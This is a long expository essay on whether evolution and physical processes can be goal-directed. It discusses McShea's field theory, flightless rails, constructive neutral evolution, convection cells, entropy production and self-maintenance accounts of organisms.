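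McShea agrees that no mind or life-force has guided evolution, but he thinks evolution could still be goal-directed. A bacterium swimming towards food has no such guide either, and biologists still call it goal-directed. Although a lineage consists of living things and isn't itself alive, McShea sees no reason to rule out in advance that it could be goal-directed in the same way.

### The rail that lost flight twice

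His main example is the white-throated rail, a bird that can fly on Madagascar but not on Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles. Hume and Martill, in *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, compared fossils from two sites on the atoll. Two wing bones from the older site look almost the same as those of today's flightless rail. The sea then covered the whole atoll and wiped out its land animals. A leg bone from about 100,000 years ago, after the land had re-emerged, again has the features of a bird that was losing or had lost the ability to fly. Rails from Madagascar must therefore have settled on Aldabra at least twice and lost flight each time. Hume and Martill think the most important reason was that Aldabra had no land predators or competing mammals.

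In McShea's terms, the lineage is the small guided thing and the island's ecology is the field. A rail with no predators can feed and nest on the ground, and flying may even be a disadvantage if the wind carries birds out to sea. These conditions are physical, cover a larger area than the rails' own habitat, and lasted as long as flightlessness took to evolve. Other conditions, such as the thickness of the undergrowth, could have changed many times without affecting the argument.

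McShea calls the lineage plastic because it arrived at flightlessness twice, and persistent because random variation must often have threatened to take it in another direction. The evidence for both is weaker than it looks. The two starting points were nearly identical, a flying rail from Madagascar landing on the same atoll each time, so we can't learn much about plasticity from the matching results. Other birds provide better evidence. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* (van de Crommenacker, Bunbury and colleagues, 2019) reports that birds from 26 families have lost flight, many of them on islands without predators, and these lineages had different starting points. The evidence for persistence is limited because three bones can't show whether wings began to grow back and then shrank again. Selection probably corrected such deviations, but we infer this from the theory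 of selection, not from the fossils.

The rail also shows why a field has to be stable. Van de Crommenacker and colleagues estimate that the living Aldabra rail took at most 80,000 to 130,000 years to lose flight, which is among the fastest known cases. When people brought cats to the atoll, flying suddenly became an advantage, and the rails had no time to evolve it again. They vanished from the island of Grande Terre in the mid-1800s and from Picard around 1910. (After people had removed the cats from Picard, conservationists released 18 rails there in 1999. Twenty years later there were more than 2,500.)

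### Is this only a new name for selection?

McShea accepts the objection that "the ecological field guided the rail" just means "natural selection favoured flightless rails". He says he is restating natural selection on purpose, to show that it has the same structure as a bacterium in a food gradient.

Natural selection resembles the movement of *E. coli* in that changes arise at random and the surroundings affect which ones continue. Just as the bacterium turns in random directions, a population of rails produces chicks with slightly longer or shorter wings, whether or not these would be useful, and the better-suited chicks leave more offspring.

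But a bacterium stays the same cell while it moves, whereas a lineage "moves" only because new birds replace old ones. McShea needs the lineage to count as a single thing, so he relies on two ideas from the 1970s. The philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual because it has a beginning and an end in time. Some palaeontologists also modelled species as identical particles that could only split or die out. McShea also lets the particles respond to their ecology.

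It is harder to say which part of the ecology is the field. An island affects its animals in many ways, and McShea counts only the conditions relevant to the trait in question. If we identify those conditions by looking at how the trait changed, the field explains nothing. We would have to name them first and make a prediction, for example that birds will tend to lose flight on islands without predators and keep it on islands with them. But a biologist would make the same prediction without field theory. So the complaint seems right about the rail, where the field adds no new explanation, but it doesn't count against McShea's broader claim that selection and bacterial swimming are the same kind of process.

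### A ratchet that needs no advantage

Some trends in evolution may not come from any advantage at all. Stoltzfus (1999), in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, explained how cells could become more complicated through a series of changes, none of which is an improvement:

1. A spare part appears by accident, such as a second copy of a gene. The cell could lose it again without harm.
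2. The spare can do another part's job, so a mutation that damages the other part no longer matters. The mutation can spread through the population by luck.
3. The damaged part now depends on the spare. Cells that lose the spare do badly, and selection removes them.
4. The same thing happens again with other parts.

McShea compares this to an office that hires the boss's nephew for no good reason. The nephew starts doing various jobs because he can, and after a while the office can't run without him.

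One likely example, which biologists have studied in detail, is a pump that keeps compartments inside the cell at the right acidity. According to the University of Oregon's *Evolution of complexity reconstructed using 'molecular time travel'*, part of the pump is a ring that contains two kinds of protein in most species but three in fungi. To find out where the third kind came from, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues reconstructed the ancient proteins and tested them in living yeast (*Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, 2012). Originally, a single protein could fill positions in the ring that now take two different ones. Then its gene was duplicated, and each copy lost a different one of the surfaces that attach it to its neighbours, so the ring now can't form without both proteins. Putting just one historical mutation into each copy of the ancestral protein was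 enough to make both copies necessary. The researchers found no sign that the more complicated ring does anything new.

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the pump with haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin's units may have begun to pair up without any benefit, but the molecule gained useful properties as soon as the pairs joined into groups of four.

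McShea counts the ratchet as goal-directed because its third step is selection, which comes from the ecology, and the ecology is a field. The extra protein in the pump may have spread by luck, but it stays because cells without it do worse. The surroundings matter even though the fault is inside the cell, since yeast without a working pump can grow in acidic liquid but not in neutral liquid.

There is even some evidence of plasticity. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications, all independent of the one in fungi, after which the two copies seem to have diverged similarly.

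### Whether a ratchet recovers lost ground

Persistence is harder to find. Suppose a ratchet adds one indispensable part every million years, so that a lineage has 50 after 50 million years. Then, through a very unlikely series of mutations, it loses ten. The ratchet doesn't add parts any faster to compensate, so after 100 million years the lineage has 90 parts instead of 100, and it stays ten behind permanently. Similarly, a wedge behind the wheel of a parked car stops the car from rolling downhill but doesn't push it back up if someone moves it.

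McShea could reply that we should look at the population. Cells that lack a part do arise, and selection removes them. If 20% of the cells lack it and they leave half as many offspring as the rest, their share falls below 1% in five generations. The population does recover from the disturbance, but only to the number of parts it had before. Selection against loss would keep a lineage at 50 parts or at 51, whichever it already had, and it never favours 51 over 50. If this gives the lineage a goal, the goal is to keep the parts it has, not to gain more.

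Stoltzfus argues that the number goes up because some changes are more likely to arise than others. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* describes the ratchet as a matter of probability, since a system has more ways to gain complexity than to return to its earlier state.

For example, some ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, store a copy of their genes in pieces and assemble a working copy from it. The assembly relies on short matching sequences at the ends of the pieces, so it can often work even when the pieces are in the wrong order. A gene in eight pieces has 5,160,960 possible arrangements, including those with pieces back to front, and only one is unscrambled. Even if most of these arrangements don't work, a gene that changes at random will almost certainly end up scrambled.

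This is a problem for McShea, because he says that trends that come purely from probability aren't goal-directed. By his rule, a field stops ciliates from losing the ability to unscramble their genes, but no field makes the genes more scrambled.

### Biases that settle at a balance

In Stoltzfus's most detailed model, the process does recover from setbacks. The model concerns trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Many genes in their mitochondria are missing some of their Ts. The cell copies the gene into RNA and inserts the missing letters there as U, which takes the place of T in RNA. Short pieces of RNA, called guides, determine where the letters go.

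Stoltzfus points out that the guides must have existed before the mistakes they correct, so they did not evolve for that purpose. A guide starts as a copy of part of the gene, and if the letter were already missing from the gene, it would be missing from the guide too. At first the guide was a spare copy, and it then made the loss of letters harmless.

Suppose a guide covers *n* places where a T could be missing, and that mutations delete a T *r* times as often as they put one back. If *E* letters are missing, the gene loses another at a rate proportional to *r*(*n* − *E*) and regains one at a rate proportional to *E*. With 22 places and *r* = 10, the relative rates are:

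| Letters missing from the gene | Rate of losing another | Rate of regaining one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 210 | 1 |
| 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 | 0 | 22 |

The number settles around 20, or in general around *nr*/(*r* + 1). If some accident restored ten letters to the gene, it would start losing them again, quickly at first and then more slowly, just as coffee cools fastest when it is hottest. This is persistence in the full sense. It is also plasticity, because the gene ends up near 20 whether it starts above or below. (The value of 10 for *r* is Stoltzfus's estimate from a stretch of one gene where editing supplies 74 of the 81 U's.)

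The ratchet still matters in this model because it keeps the guide in the cell, while the bias returns the number of missing letters to equilibrium. The cell can safely lose the guide only when no letters are missing, and the chance of finding the gene in that state is 1/(*r* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>. Even with 12 places and *r* = 4, that is about one in 244 million.

McShea gives an example of mutation bias without a ratchet. When mutations change a letter in the RNA of the virus that causes Covid-19, they produce a U more often than they would by chance. U's therefore build up until they harm the virus so much that selection prevents any further increase. A strain with few U's will gain them, and a strain that loses some after reaching this balance will gain them back. McShea concludes that the trend is goal-directed and that its field is the chemistry behind the bias.

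The virus recovers from disturbances better than the ratchet does, but its "field" is less convincing. McShea says the bias comes partly from the structures of the letters. A letter's structure isn't larger than the letter and doesn't surround it, so it fails the basic conditions for a field. If it counted as one anyway, it would be hard to think of a physical cause that didn't.

Such biases might also influence visible traits. McShea cites Gene Hunt's 2007 study of a genus of ostracods, small crustaceans with a two-part shell. Over 40 million years, they tended to evolve in the directions in which individuals within a population already varied. If this is common, it undermines both field theory and the classical view, described by Stoltzfus (2012) in *Constructive neutral evolution*, that only selection can give evolution a direction.

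### Selection by survival alone

Selection normally acts on things that reproduce. The biologist Ford Doolittle has suggested that it can also act on things that merely last, including the cycles that carry elements such as nitrogen through living things and their surroundings. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* explains the idea with a population of individuals that never reproduce. If some acquire features that help them survive, those features become more common as the others disappear. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

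Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, tested the idea in a computer model. (McShea and Babcock are among the co-authors.) The model has a nutrient with three forms and four species, A to D, that convert one form into another. There are two ways to recycle the nutrient:

- **Short cycle:** A turns form 1 into form 2, and B turns it back into form 1.
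- **Long cycle:** C turns form 1 into form 3, D turns that into form 2, and B turns it back into form 1.

By-products of A and B react with a store of another substance, which could represent frozen greenhouse gas, for example. Once they have used up the store, the substance enters the environment, feedback raises its level further, and it suppresses species C. The long cycle then collapses and the short one replaces it.

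Whether the short cycle took over depended on how slowly the model's climate ran relative to its biology. In one pair of runs, it took over when the climate was 10 times slower, but nothing changed when the climate was 20 times slower. Boyle and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, the mutation rate and the strength of the climate feedback, averaging 1,000 simulations for each combination. With the feedback switched on, the short cycle generally won, even though selection within each species was equally strong in both cycles. The average amount of the nutrient fell, so the short cycle wasn't better for life as a whole.

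The species in the model still reproduce and evolve in the usual way, and only the competition between the two cycles depends on survival alone. The result is less surprising because the researchers built the model so that the by-products of the short cycle could harm the long one. It shows only that such selection is possible. The researchers suggest that something similar happened over two billion years ago, when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and made most of the planet uninhabitable for cycles that needed an oxygen-free environment. But they expect such events to be rare. A separate model gave a rough estimate of 1 in 20 for the chance that all the necessary steps occur.

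Boyle and colleagues connect their results with field theory, but the word "persistence" can mislead here. In "persistence selection" it means lasting a long time, as a granite boulder does, rather than recovering from disturbances, which a boulder doesn't do. The short cycle prevails because the change in the climate is hard to reverse, so its success resembles the ratchet more than the mutation bias. To show that the cycle had a goal, one would have to disturb it after it has prevailed and see whether it recovered.

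### Trends that are only luck

A trend can also arise without any guide. Without a wall, a lineage in the random-walk model will typically be about 20 units from its starting size after 400 steps. On a graph this can look like a steady rise, with dips from which the lineage seems to recover. McShea doesn't count such a trend as goal-directed, and he says the same of a trend that has many unrelated causes and nothing larger guiding the changes in one direction. For example, animals might grow larger because food is plentiful, then larger again because predators have multiplied, then smaller in a famine and larger in a cold period.

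Mayr doubted in 1983 that anyone could ever prove that a trait was due to chance. Stoltzfus objects that Mayr used "chance" for everything except selection, including mutation and development, which have physical causes and partly predictable results. Stoltzfus's own theory, constructive neutral evolution, predicts results that biologists can measure. For example, when a gene is duplicated and both copies survive through this process, each copy should end up about half as active as the original, on average.

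The best evidence against pure chance is repetition. If ten separate lineages are each equally likely to grow or shrink, the chance that they all grow or all shrink is 1 in 512. The history of life as a whole has happened only once, so this test can't be applied to the largest trends. The number of species has recovered after each mass extinction, which looks like persistence, but McShea leaves open how many recoveries it would take to rule out chance, and how fast or similar they would have to be.

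Weak guidance is especially hard to detect. A lineage that moves in its favoured direction 52 times in 100, like the *E. coli* in the channel, needs about 2,500 steps before its expected progress is twice the distance that an unguided lineage would typically wander. Lee and McShea had about a hundred times as many moves, and few fossil records have close to that many.

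## Systems driven by energy gradients

The biologist Stanley Salthe has proposed that a flow of energy, not natural selection, gives evolution its direction. He sees the history of life as development in the same sense as an embryo's growth, and he applies the same principles to hurricanes and to the currents in a heated layer of liquid. His theory is not mainstream, but it raises the question, for evolution and hurricanes alike, of whether a difference in energy can guide a system or only power it. The heated liquid is the simplest of these examples and the one physicists understand best.

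### A liquid between two plates

Suppose a thin layer of liquid fills the gap between two horizontal metal plates, and the lower plate is slightly warmer. At first the liquid is still, and heat passes up through it by conduction, as it would through a solid. The warm liquid at the bottom has expanded, so it is lighter than the liquid above it. If a small blob of it drifts upwards, it enters cooler surroundings and buoyancy pushes it further up. But friction slows the blob and it loses its extra heat on the way, so it stops when the temperature difference between the plates is small.

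The Rayleigh number compares the buoyancy with the two effects that oppose it:

*R* = *gα*Δ*T* *d*³ / (*νκ*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *α* is how much the liquid expands per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the plates, *d* is the depth of the layer, *ν* is the liquid's viscosity, and *κ* is how fast heat spreads through it. Between rigid plates, the liquid starts to circulate when *R* passes about 1,708. For water at room temperature in a layer 5 mm deep, that happens at a difference of about 1 °C. Doubling the depth multiplies *R* by eight, so a 10 mm layer needs only about an eighth of a degree. The threshold is lower when the liquid can slide freely along the surfaces above and below it, and *Pattern Formation in Rayleigh Benard Convection* (2011) gives a value of about 658 for that case.

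Above the threshold, small chance movements grow instead of dying out. The liquid can't rise everywhere, so it rises in some places and sinks in others. It often settles into convection cells in the form of long rolls that lie side by side, with neighboring rolls turning in opposite directions. At the critical spacing given in *Wave-number Selection by Target Patterns and Side Walls in Rayleigh-Benard Convection*, each roll is almost exactly as wide as the layer is deep, although nothing on the plates marks out that width.

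If someone stirs the liquid very gently, the rolls recover. A stronger disturbance may leave a different pattern, because more than one is stable. *Spiral Defect Chaos in Large Aspect Ratio Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* describes calculations by Busse and Clever, who found a range of widths at which steady, straight rolls should last. Outside that range the pattern breaks up. *Rayleigh-Benard Convection with a Radial Ramp in Plate Separation* reports, for example, that in a dish whose depth varied, defects formed where the rolls had become too narrow to be stable. But the experiments in *Spiral Defect Chaos*, which used a very wide, round dish, produced a chaotic pattern of rotating spirals even inside the range, where the calculations predicted steady rolls.

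Whether the layer is persistent depends on which goal an observer chooses for it. It reliably returns to carrying heat by circulation, but much less reliably to any particular set of rolls.

### Driving and steering

The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such patterns *dissipative structures*. They last only while energy flows through them, and they help reduce the difference that drives the flow. De Castro and McShea (2022), in *Applying the Prigogine view of dissipative systems to the major transitions*, use the hurricane as an example. Some parcels of air happen to move in the same direction, and the heat gradient between the lower and upper atmosphere amplifies their movement. They sweep up other parcels until the whole mass of air is turning. De Castro and McShea think one could call the finished structure the system's "aim" or "goal", because it arises predictably from many different small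 beginnings.

This is a fair description of plasticity, but it overstates the roles of chance and heat. NOAA lists an existing weather disturbance among the ingredients for a hurricane, so warm water alone is not enough. Hurricanes north of the equator turn anticlockwise because of the Earth's rotation, not by chance. The surrounding winds largely determine where a hurricane goes. They often carry it over land or cold water, where it dies, and it doesn't turn back towards the warm water it depends on.

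A bacterium turns back towards its food. In Lee and McShea's channel, the attractant steered *E. coli* without giving it any energy. A hurricane, by contrast, gets energy from the heat beneath it, but that heat does not steer it towards more heat.

In the convection experiments, heat from below drives the liquid, but the depth of the layer sets the width of the rolls and the side walls affect their shape. Researchers can produce concentric rings instead of straight rolls by also warming the dish gently from the side. A minor flow of heat can therefore determine the pattern while the main flow from below supplies most of the power.

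McShea raised a similar difficulty in 2023. He wanted to count energy gradients as fields. For an embryo, the gradient is the difference in free energy between food, such as sugar, and the carbon dioxide and water it turns into. For the history of life, it is the difference between sunlight and the heat the Earth radiates back into space. But he doubted that a flow of heat could direct anything as intricate as the development of an embryo. Similarly, electricity drives every stage of a washing machine's programme but doesn't explain why the rinse comes after the wash.

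McShea tentatively proposes that nested fields steer evolution. Large chemical gradients in an embryo contain smaller ones, and he suggests that ecological conditions may be nested in the same way, with planet-wide conditions containing those of a region or a pond. If each level directs the evolution of whatever is inside it, and the resulting trends are persistent and plastic, he thinks the trends are probably goal-directed.

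He calls this speculation and says there is little data. Even if he is right, his answer doesn't help Salthe much. Ecological conditions steer evolution through natural selection, so evolution would run on energy from sunlight but still get its direction from selection, as most biologists already believe.

### Does the history of life follow a predictable path?

De Castro and McShea offer more specific evidence that life develops along a predictable path. They look at how many levels of organism have become nested inside one another. Cells with a nucleus contain the descendants of free-living bacteria, animals and plants consist of such cells, and some animals form colonies that behave rather like single organisms. These are their dates for the first example of each level:

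| Level | First appearance (billion years ago) | Wait since the previous level (billion years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bacteria | 3.8 | – |
| Cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Multicellular organisms | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Colonies | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The waits between new levels get shorter. De Castro and McShea argue that in a passive trend they would get longer, as they do for a random walk beside a wall. In the usual simulations, a constant push towards higher levels doesn't shorten the waits either. Cells inside a body lose parts that they would need to live alone, and this ratchet can explain why levels rarely disappear, but not why new ones arrive faster.

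Their explanation is that each level supplies material for the next. Four types of cell arranged in groups of three give 64 combinations. A colony can draw on cells, whole animals and other species, as when termites farm fungi that help them digest wood. De Castro and McShea add a thermodynamic cause. Larger systems with more levels use up energy gradients faster, and the two researchers think changes that increase this use tend to be amplified.

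Four dates are very few to support a law of development, since the three intervals between them would get shorter each time in one out of six random orderings. De Castro and McShea accept that they can't rule out a series of unrelated events, but point out that a finer scale with nine dates gives a curve of the same shape. They also say that someone still has to work out whether their proposed causes are strong enough to produce the acceleration.

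Extending the curve in either direction also causes problems. If the step from chemistry to bacteria belongs on the curve, it should have taken more than two billion years, but the Earth was only about 0.7 billion years old when the first bacteria on the list appeared. De Castro and McShea speculate that life began somewhere else. A simpler explanation is that the curve doesn't go back that far. In the other direction, the next level should take less than 520 million years to arrive, and 480 million have already passed. De Castro and McShea suggest that neighbouring termite mounds, or the Earth's whole biosphere, might form higher levels, but neither is as clearly a new individual as a multicellular animal is.

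### The claim that flows maximise entropy production

The thermodynamic part of this argument draws on the principle of maximum entropy production. Entropy rises when heat flows from something hot to something cold. If heat flows at a steady rate *Q* between temperatures *T*<sub>hot</sub> and *T*<sub>cold</sub>, measured in kelvins, the rate of entropy production is

*Q*(1/*T*<sub>cold</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>hot</sub>).

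Niven (2009), in *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, states the principle that a system with fixed flows or fixed gradients will settle into the steady state that produces the most entropy.

Convection seems to be a good example. Suppose the plates stay at 310 and 300 kelvins, and 100 joules of heat pass through the motionless liquid each second. This heat flow produces about 0.011 joules per kelvin of entropy each second. Circulating liquid carries more heat between the same two temperatures, so it produces more entropy, and above the threshold the liquid does circulate.

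But suppose a heater supplies exactly 100 joules per second, whatever the temperature of the lower plate. Circulation now carries the same heat with a smaller temperature difference between the plates. If the difference falls from 10 kelvins to 5, entropy production drops by about half, to 0.0055 joules per kelvin per second. The liquid still circulates, although it would produce more entropy by staying still. So the stable state isn't always the one with the highest entropy production.

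Physicists have raised other doubts. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007) found no proof that the most stable of several steady states produces the most entropy, and called the claim doubtful in general. *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007) gave a simple chemical reaction as a counterexample. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) gave another, and pointed out that some atmospheric studies in this literature consider only energy that crosses the system's boundaries. So results that seem to support a single principle may be about different quantities.

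The principle has some support. Niven describes a derivation that holds under certain conditions, and *Maximum Entropy Production and Non-Gaussian Climate Variability* (2016) found that the distribution of important climate variables is consistent with the principle. The paper also states that the principle has no universal proof. At present it is best treated as a hypothesis to test on each kind of system rather than as a law.

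People who write about purpose have often been less cautious. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, says that all self-organised systems obey the principle, including those he thinks have no goals. De Castro and McShea use it to help explain why life gains new levels. *Darwinian Evolution as a Product of the Second Law* (2024) argues more modestly that living things came into existence because there are gradients in the universe. This claim is easier to defend because it could be true even if no organism produces as much entropy as it could.

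### Terminal and targeted processes

In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that under field theory, almost any physical change can count as goal-directed if every gradient counts as a field. He calls a process "terminal" if it simply runs down towards equilibrium, and "targeted" if it uses the same thermodynamic tendencies to stay away from equilibrium.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) had already set out the distinction between terminal and targeted processes in more detail in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. Sugar spreading through a cup of tea and frozen food thawing on a kitchen counter are terminal processes. Each stops when it can't go any further in that direction. A targeted process instead stops at a state that depends on conditions inside the system, and reaching that state takes work. Lifting a book from the floor onto a shelf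 is one of their simpler examples.

The marble in the bowl is clearly terminal because it does no work to keep itself from coming to rest. The bacterium is clearly targeted because it uses energy from food to replace its parts and to keep its internal concentrations different from those outside. This difference doesn't depend on how directly either of them moves.

The convection cell is harder to classify because it stays far from equilibrium for as long as the heat lasts. Deacon and García-Valdecasas still call it terminal, partly because it uses up the gradient it depends on. If someone switches off the heat, a circulating layer does reach an even temperature faster than a still one would. This argument needs only faster entropy production, not the maximum. But in most experiments someone keeps the plates at steady temperatures, so the rolls don't use up their gradient. A better reason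 for calling them terminal is that their form comes from the heating, the liquid and the container, and nothing in the rolls helps keep the lower plate warm.

A candle flame helps to maintain its own supply of fuel and oxygen. Its heat melts the wax, which rises through the wick, turns into vapour and burns. The hot gas then rises and draws in fresh air from below. The flame therefore uses a process that runs towards equilibrium to stay away from equilibrium. It looks targeted by the short definition from 2025.

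By the longer 2023 account, a candle flame is probably terminal because it consumes the wax it needs. But a bacterium in a sealed flask also consumes its food and eventually dies. Deacon and García-Valdecasas add that self-organised processes can't reproduce and can only spread by disturbing whatever is next to them. They would presumably count one candle lighting another as spreading. But mules can't reproduce either, and nobody would call them terminal for that reason.

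Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, distinguish organisms from flames by their resilience. Flames and convection cells maintain themselves, but they withstand far fewer kinds of disturbance than living things. Organisms have reserves, negative feedback and several ways of producing what they need. A candle flame has a small reserve in its pool of melted wax, but it can't switch to another fuel when the wax runs out. *E. coli* can live on many sugars, and it slows its metabolism when food is scarce.

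If resilience is the criterion, no sharp line separates the flame from the bacterium. Deacon and García-Valdecasas can draw a sharper one by requiring at least two self-organising processes that stop each other from running down, as in a model of Deacon's. This requirement excludes the flame, but it is much stricter than staying away from equilibrium. The distinction therefore clearly separates the marble from the bacterium, but how it classifies the cases in between depends on which version one uses.

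### What field theorists can reply

Field theorists had published much of a reply to the 2025 objection before it appeared. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes find food. Microbes would then seem as mechanical as falling rocks, but their behaviour would not have changed, so they would be no less goal-directed. Like McShea, Babcock grades goal-directedness by how far a thing can stray from its path and still return, which puts a bacterium well above a ball in a bowl.

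Babcock is right that a process doesn't lose its goal when physicists explain it. But this only answers people who deny that the marble has a goal because its behaviour is simple and predictable. García-Valdecasas denies it because the marble does nothing to resist equilibrium, and that objection doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the marble's motion.

Field theorists can reply better with Babcock and McShea's distinction between goal-directedness and self-direction. A system is self-directed, on their view, if the fields that guide its parts lie inside it. Field theorists could say that García-Valdecasas has described self-direction, and that the marble and the flame are still goal-directed in a weaker sense. He and Deacon already accept part of this picture, because they agree that each process inside an organism takes its direction from conditions outside that process. Those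 conditions are still inside the organism, like the gradients in an embryo.

The reply is weaker on the question of how self-directed something is. Babcock and McShea measure this by how many fields a system contains and how deeply they are nested. A hurricane has an eye, a surrounding wall of cloud, and thunderstorms at its edges that sometimes produce tornadoes. This is plenty of structure at several scales, but none of it keeps the storm over warm water.

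## Self-maintenance and self-direction

A bacterium spends much of its energy rebuilding its own parts. Mossio and Bich think this activity gives it an end, whatever is happening in the liquid around it. In their words, "biological systems are what they do". An organism exists only because of its activity, so they identify the end of that activity with the organism's own continued existence.

The self-maintenance account is the main rival to field theory. Kant had already described organisms as things whose parts produce one another. But many lifeless processes are also circular, so Mossio and Bich had to work out which kind of circularity matters for goal-directedness.

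### Constraints that produce one another

In a cell, chemical reactions and flows of matter are processes, and the structures that channel them are constraints. An enzyme, for example, is a protein that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. It wears out over a much longer time than a single reaction takes, and the cell has to replace it.

A simplified bacterium shows how the circle closes:

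1. The membrane keeps nutrients and large molecules inside the cell.
2. Ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, use these nutrients to build enzymes.
3. Some of the enzymes speed up the reactions that make fats for the membrane.
4. The new fats replace damaged membrane, which goes on holding everything in, including the material for new ribosomes.

Each constraint helps to maintain the next:

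membrane → ribosomes → enzymes → membrane

Mossio and Bich call this *closure of constraints*. According to *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, the constraints must depend on one another and help maintain one another. The cell is still physically open, since food comes in and waste goes out.

A steam engine has constraints too. Its cylinder and piston direct the expanding steam so that it does useful work instead of just spreading out. But none of that work goes into making a new cylinder, whereas a cell rebuilds its constraints using part of the work they make possible.

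The water cycle is a harder case. Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, lakes evaporate into clouds, and clouds bring rain. The philosopher Georg Toepfer counts the cycle as teleological for this reason. Mossio and Bich disagree because the slope of the ground directs the river, and the cycle doesn't produce that slope. A river does cut its own bed, but the water would go on circulating if it didn't, whereas a bacterium that stopped making membrane would soon cease to exist.

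A cell's enzymes help make the membrane that will hold its later enzymes, so this circular dependence doesn't require anything to run backwards in time. We can explain why a cell contains enzymes by what enzymes do, because earlier enzymes did the same thing and the cell still exists as a result.

### How a living thing can fail

If a cell must do certain things to keep existing, it can fail to do them. Mossio and Bich treat the conditions for its existence as the standard for its activity, and they identify its functions with the constraints in the circle. The laws of physics contain no such standard. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* gives the example of two chicks, one normal and one too malformed to live. The same laws account for both chicks, and they give no basis for saying that either has gone wrong.

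This solves a problem for accounts that define goals by behaviour. On Mossio and Bich's account, Ehring's bird of prey, which only ever wounds its victims, is failing, because it will starve. But the faulty thermostat that holds a house at 12 °C works just as well in the cold, and the standard it fails to meet is the owner's.

This may not amount to a real "ought". A cell must repair its membrane to survive, but it doesn't follow that the cell ought to survive. Mossio and Bich don't need that conclusion, only a standard that comes from the system rather than from an observer. Whether a cell holds together or falls apart doesn't depend on anyone observing it.

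A more practical difficulty is that the standard has only two grades, alive and dead. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) revised the account partly because it could not describe a living cell as doing something badly. Cells adjust their processes to their needs. They make ATP, the molecule that supplies their reactions with energy, when they are short of it, and they make particular proteins when they need them. To do this they use constraints that act on other constraints, such as kinases, enzymes that can switch other enzymes on or off in response to signals. A cell that keeps breaking down glucose when it has plenty of ATP is therefore making a mistake, even if it survives.

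Bich calls this *regulatory control* and now requires it for teleology. The requirement excludes flames, a case that Mossio and Bich had left open. A flame arguably maintains itself, but with a single constraint, so it has no separate part that could regulate the rest. The requirement also excludes ecosystems, at least until someone shows that they regulate themselves. The drawback is that a very simple cell that rebuilt its parts without regulating them would have no goal either, although it would satisfy the original definition.

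### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), looked for the least that a system needs in order to act. First, it must be an individual, which means that its own activity marks it off from its surroundings. (A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.) It must also be an active source of its interaction with the surroundings, and it must regulate that interaction by a norm of its own. They tried out these conditions on five cases:

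| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

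It is difficult to say what makes a system the source of an interaction. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because soaring birds get much of theirs from moving air, a problem Rosenblueth and colleagues ran into. Statistics don't help much either, because after the first split second, someone who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone who falls off it.

Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment, each affects how the other changes:

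d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

These equations are symmetrical. But *F* and *G* also depend on background conditions, such as whether the diver's feet are on the ground. An agent can sometimes change one of these conditions, *p*, from its own side:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The diver does this by jumping. Gravity determines nearly everything afterwards, but the diver's muscles started the fall. A gliding bird does it by tilting its wings slightly.

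For the system to count as an agent, the change must also help to maintain some of the processes that make it up. These processes can be chemical, but Barandiaran and colleagues also mention habits and large-scale patterns of brain activity. A robot doesn't meet this condition just because its parts are bolted together and its designer finds it useful. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this kind of approach can extend agency to groups and to people working with machines.

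### Mistakes and markers

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) make norms part of goal-directedness itself, not only of agency. On their view, goal-directed actions must be reliable, accurate, timely and effective. A blood clot, for example, must form only at a wound, soon enough, and at the right size. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence would miss most of this. If the goal were a plugged blood vessel, a clot that grew steadily in a healthy artery would score high even if it killed the patient.

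Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that wounds expose to the blood. Hill and colleagues call a sign like this a *marker*. A system that relies on markers can go wrong while every part of it works normally. For example, platelets can meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit inside an artery and start a clot there, which can block the artery.

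Hill and colleagues also use markers against field theory. The worm *C. elegans* encounters some dangerous bacteria that smell like food. It can learn to avoid a smell that used to attract it, although neither the bacteria nor the smell has changed. Field theorists can say that the smell is a field that guides the worm both before and after it learns. But then something inside the worm determines whether it approaches or retreats, as in Babcock and McShea's example of the switched gene.

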